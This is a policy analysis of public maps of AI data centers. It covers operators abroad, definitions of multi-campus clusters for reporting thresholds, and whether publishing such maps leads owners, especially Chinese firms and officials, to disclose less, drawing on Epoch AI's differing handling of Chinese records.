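| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Negligible |
| Nobody identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran projects that made up about three quarters of the investment whose operator was known, and 56% of all investment in projects described as AI-related. A government that built data centers at home to escape foreign control may therefore still have foreign companies running the most important ones.

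These shares are rough. The researchers started with an AI search tool and checked its results by hand, and they warn that public sources leave out many Chinese projects. The unknown operators matter most for a regulator, because a government can't claim authority through a company that nobody has identified. Epoch AI's hub includes a confidence rating for each site's owner, so readers can at least see which ones are uncertain. A mandatory register for companies would remove most of the doubt within the country that ran it.

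A legal claim doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on a government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements. Host governments have a strong position because the data center is on their soil. Brookings points out that they may have legal powers to make companies hand over data or change how a site runs, and that even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests.

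Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied which countries could use this position to regulate AI. In October 2023 they counted six hyperscalers' cloud regions, the areas where customers can rent computing capacity. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 offered GPUs, and China and the United States had almost half of those. Fifteen other countries had chips recent enough to be useful for training and could in principle demand an audit before anyone trained a model there. Another 13 had only older chips, better suited to running finished models, so their main power would be to decide which systems to allow at home.

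Most of the world's countries hosted no GPUs from these companies. They have nothing to inspect, but a public map could still show them which foreign governments have power over the AI services their citizens use.

The census is three years old and left out Google's own processors. It also counted regions, not chips, so a region with a handful of GPUs weighed as much as one with thousands. Epoch's hub partly makes up for this by giving a size for each site it has found, but it covers few sites outside the United States. Neither source shows what work each site does, and Brookings argues that the United States has to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries.

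### Several campuses as one

A LessWrong commenter suggested that a hyperscaler could connect several campuses by fiber and train one model across them. Whether a regulator would notice depends on how the law defines a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They note that companies usually put an AI cluster in one place to avoid the overhead of long-distance communication.

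The 2023 order used a narrower definition until the Commerce Department could write its own. It counted machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. A company with four campuses of 40,000 H100s each would have had a total capacity of about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than three times the threshold, but no single campus would have reached it. The company would not have had to report anything under the rule for clusters, although a training run above 10²⁶ operations would still have triggered the separate rule for models.

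The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition and raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. It counted machines as connected if they were linked through other machines, so a chain of campuses might have qualified as one cluster. But the bureau's explanation referred to "networking," while the text of the proposed rule said "data center networking," so a company could have argued that a fiber line between two cities was not part of a data center's network. The bureau did not issue a final rule, which might have settled the question.

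A public map can show that one company has several large campuses near each other. Fiber is mostly underground and its routes are often proprietary, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the campuses are connected or how fast the links are, but a regulator can ask the company. Epoch could add up the capacity of each owner's nearby sites and label the total as the most they could do together, but it would still be guessing about the connections.

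Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training over slower connections will make any given threshold harder to enforce. If they are right, a regulator would do better to base its threshold on the total number of chips a company controls, which it can get from sales records and company reports without a map.

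## Whether publication makes owners hide more

Regulators who use a public map of AI data centers depend partly on the sites' owners, who supply some of the evidence behind it. If publication leads owners to disclose less, later editions of the map will be worse. For example, a company might announce a new cluster and name its chips, and analysts might add the cluster to a database. If a foreign government then used the entry to decide whom to sanction, the company might say less about its next cluster. If neighbors used the entry to organize a protest, the company might ask officials to black out parts of its next permit.

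If owners became more secretive, a map like Epoch AI's would lose much of its information about chips, tenants and future plans, which depends on sources such as press releases that companies can stop issuing. It would lose much less about power capacity, because the buildings would still be visible in archived satellite images.

### China's supercomputers and databases

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese supercomputer announcements often led to American sanctions, according to Pilz and colleagues. The US government was worried about military use of the machines, so it put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China began to release less information. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500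 ranking.

That boycott may have ended. Heffernan's market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that a Chinese system, LineShine, leads the November 2026 list.

Since October 2022, US export controls on AI chips have given Chinese owners another reason not to disclose details of their data centers. A company that described a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips would be publishing evidence against its own supplier.

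In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted foreign access to other sources of data that year, partly because American think tank reports had alarmed senior officials. The reports drew on public Chinese sources and covered sensitive subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organizations, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Journal named Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) among the think tanks.

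The affected databases held company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks, according to investingLive. At least two of these would be useful for mapping Chinese data centers, because registrations can show who is behind an obscure company and procurement documents can show which chips a buyer ordered.

The Journal's account of Beijing's motives came from unnamed people, but CSET confirmed that it had lost some access. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, a spokesperson said that CSET and many other organizations and university libraries had received notice in March of changes to their access to CNKI, a database of Chinese academic work. So libraries that had published nothing about the Chinese military lost access too. CSET said it would continue its work despite the changes. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions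 Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that the restrictions make both countries less safe, since each needs information about the other to avoid miscalculating.

It is hard to tell how much of this the think tanks caused. The Journal, quoted by Schneider and Zhang (2023) in ChinaTalk, said the wider campaign was meant to secure the party's control over narratives about China. Only the part aimed at databases "began in earnest" after the reports. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) describes how Chinese officials have stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, including figures on land sales, cremations and soy sauce production. A government that was withholding data for other reasons might have restricted some of the databases even without the think tanks' reports.

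The reports that caused the alarm were also about the military. Adams (2023), in *China Tightens Its Grip on Data and Narrative*, writes that they uncovered the Communist Party's role in industry, including efforts to put civilian technology to military use. This is fairly good evidence that Beijing reacts to foreign research based on open sources, but weaker evidence that it would react the same way to a map of data centers.

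### What happened to coverage

Pilz and colleagues concluded that secrecy had only a limited effect on their data. If Chinese owners had become much more secretive, the share of the country's computing capacity that they found should have shrunk. The systems they found made up 14% of IDC's estimate of the national total in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024.

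This is the best evidence against a large effect, though it has some weaknesses. The share was lowest in 2023, when Beijing was restricting the databases, and only one year of data supports a recovery. The share also started at 14%, so it didn't have far to fall. The researchers worked mostly from announcements, news articles, academic papers and existing lists, so losing procurement records would have hurt them less than it hurt people who study the Chinese military.

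The total could also stay steady while owners change which systems they disclose. The dataset included only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, compared with 20 to 37% of its H100s and H200s worldwide. Some of the gap is due to missing detail, since the researchers could count a Chinese system by its reported speed without knowing which chips it used. But Pilz and colleagues also suggest that Chinese companies may try to avoid American scrutiny, even for chips they imported legally.

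Secrecy had not completely hidden the hardware used for the best-known models. The researchers could name a supercomputer that the developer had used, or plausibly could have used, for about two thirds of the largest reported Chinese training runs and about half of those worldwide.

### What Chinese owners still advertise

Sugon, one of the sanctioned companies, showed its Dawning 8000 at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Huawei, which is also on the Entity List, announced in 2025 that its cloud network had 160,000 AI chips and named several of the cities that host it, according to Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025). A company already under sanctions has less to lose from publicity and still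 needs to attract customers.

Local governments also publicize their data centers. Officials in Horinger, a district of Inner Mongolia with a large Huawei campus, told foreign journalists in October 2026 that the area had 62 data center projects at various stages. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the officials put the computing power already installed for AI at 146,000 petaflops, or 1.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

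That figure is hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone can perform 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more than the officials' total for the whole area. Chinese announcements tend to leave out the number format, according to Pilz and colleagues. The officials may have been counting in 16-bit arithmetic. If Huawei's chips are about half as fast in that format, as the H100 is, the campus would supply a little over half of the total. Alternatively, Epoch's estimate could be too high.

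Owners are much quieter about customers and chips, which are the details an American sanctions official would want. The energy company Envision is building a campus in Inner Mongolia that it expects to reach 800 megawatts of IT power by the end of 2027. SemiAnalysis visited the site in September and described its power supply in detail, but Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes the future users only as two internet companies, without naming them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips, but didn't name the chip supplier.

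### Epoch's two ways of handling China

In its older database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI removes the names and links for clusters in mainland China and Hong Kong and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It keeps the full data private but may share it with trusted researchers who ask. These restrictions are meant to protect Epoch AI's public sources and reduce the risk that owners will redact information, not to prevent attacks on the sites. Epoch AI says it acted because of reports that American think tank coverage had made China less open.

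Epoch seems to have removed more than names and links. Of the 482 records in the documentation, 284 include an owner, 283 a chip type and 286 a source. Nearly 200 records lack each of these details, and they are probably the same records, most likely the Chinese ones. Most records still include a computing capacity (460) and the date the cluster began operating (475).

In November 2026, Epoch did almost the opposite with Huawei's campus in Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) names the campus, describes its three zones and notes that villages were demolished to make room for data centers. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The campus's entry in Epoch's newer database also shows seven high-resolution satellite images. Xataka reports that Epoch estimates the campus holds about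 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Epoch doesn't explain why the two practices differ in the older database's documentation or in the Horinger entry. One plausible explanation is that owners can delete the web pages the older database relies on, but not the satellite images used for Horinger. Huawei had also announced the Horinger site itself, so naming it revealed little. Epoch may also have changed its mind, since it has now retired the older database and sends readers to the newer one.

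The difference in sources explains only part of it, because the Horinger entry also uses information that owners and officials could withhold, such as the local government's completion notice and the reported chip capacity of a building due to open in 2028. That building accounts for about 37,000 of the 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for the campus. If Chinese officials and companies stopped publishing such details, Epoch could still count cooling towers at the finished buildings, but it would have to guess about a quarter of its projection.

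Epoch's restraint also can't protect the sources unless other researchers hold back too. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (May 2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, included a map of AI data centers in China. A Chinese official annoyed by such maps is unlikely to care which organization made them.

### Signs of the same reaction elsewhere

The share of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's map roughly tripled between November 2025 and September 2026, so owners clearly haven't stopped Epoch from finding data centers. But Epoch also expanded its research over those months, and more research can make up for sources that are getting worse. Companies applied for many of the permits behind today's map before the map existed, so redactions made in response to it could take a year or two to show.

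Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies were common in the United States before Epoch's map launched, so they can't be a response to it. A better test would be to count redactions in permits from the same counties before and after the launch.

Governments can also cut off access to satellite images. In March 2025, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American program. It did this to pressure Ukraine, not in response to a published map, but the suspension shows that a government can influence the companies analysts depend on. If American suppliers stopped selling sharp images of data centers, Epoch would have only the free European ones, and most of its power estimates would become much rougher.

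### Rounding, removing names, delay and access on request

Rounding can help protect a source. If a database lists a cluster as having 37,632 chips, anyone can search for that number and find the web page it came from, while a search for 40,000 finds nothing useful. Rounding protects the site itself much less, as the figures for Horinger show when they are rounded in the same way as Epoch's older Chinese records.

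| Huawei's Horinger campus | Epoch's estimate | Rounded to one significant figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, November 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 80,000 |
| IT power, November 2026 | 170 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Computing capacity, early 2028 | 141,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 |
| IT power, early 2028 | 351 megawatts | 400 megawatts |

Few Chinese campuses are close to 80,000 H100-equivalents, so anyone who follows the subject could still identify this one from the rounded figure. Researchers would lose more, because rounding to one significant figure can change a number by up to a third in either direction. Here it would reduce the projected growth in computing capacity from 74% to 25%. Rounding can also move a site across a legal threshold. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus, 53,000 H100-equivalents, is just above the threshold in the Biden order, but the rounded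 figure of 50,000 is below it.

A reader can sometimes undo part of the rounding by comparing fields. For example, a database would round an invented cluster of 12,700 H100s to 10,000 chips, which could mean anything from 9,500 to 15,000. It would also round the cluster's speed from 2.51 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to 3 × 10¹⁹, which means at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which raises the minimum from 9,500 to 12,630 chips. This works only if the reader knows the chip type, which Epoch seems to have removed, and if Epoch calculated the speed from the unrounded number of chips.

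Removing names and links makes the database harder to check. Epoch asks readers to report mistakes, but they can't correct an entry for a cluster they can't identify.

Exact dates could undo some of this protection. Epoch AI mentions concealing names and rounding numerical fields, but not changing dates. By default, it records a cluster as operational from the day it first has confirmation, which Pilz and colleagues say is usually the day someone first reported the cluster's existence. An exact date would therefore help a patient reader find the announcement. Giving only the year would fix this and barely affect studies of long-term trends.

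Someone could also skip the anonymized records and repeat the search. Epoch AI says it searched for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" and had an AI model pull the names out of the articles. Anonymization protects the sources from casual readers, and perhaps from an official who reads only the published database, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence service.

Delay would make the map much less useful for a campus that grows as fast as Horinger. In November 2026, a map that ran a year late would have shown 19,000 H100-equivalents there, less than a quarter of the current estimate. Delay would also do little to keep sources available, since an owner who objects to publication can object a year later. Epoch already saves most of its links in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, which preserves old evidence but can't replace announcements that companies decide not to make.

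Access on request keeps the exact figures available to people who can check them, which none of the other methods does. But Epoch has to decide whom to trust, and its documentation gives no criteria. A researcher at a well-known university will probably get access more easily than a journalist in a small country or a resident fighting a local project. A trusted researcher can also leak the file to the public. Access on request suits Epoch's older database fairly well, because the people who need exact figures for Chinese clusters are mostly specialists. It would suit a map of American campuses much less, since many of its users are reporters, local officials and legislators' aides who need an answer the same day.
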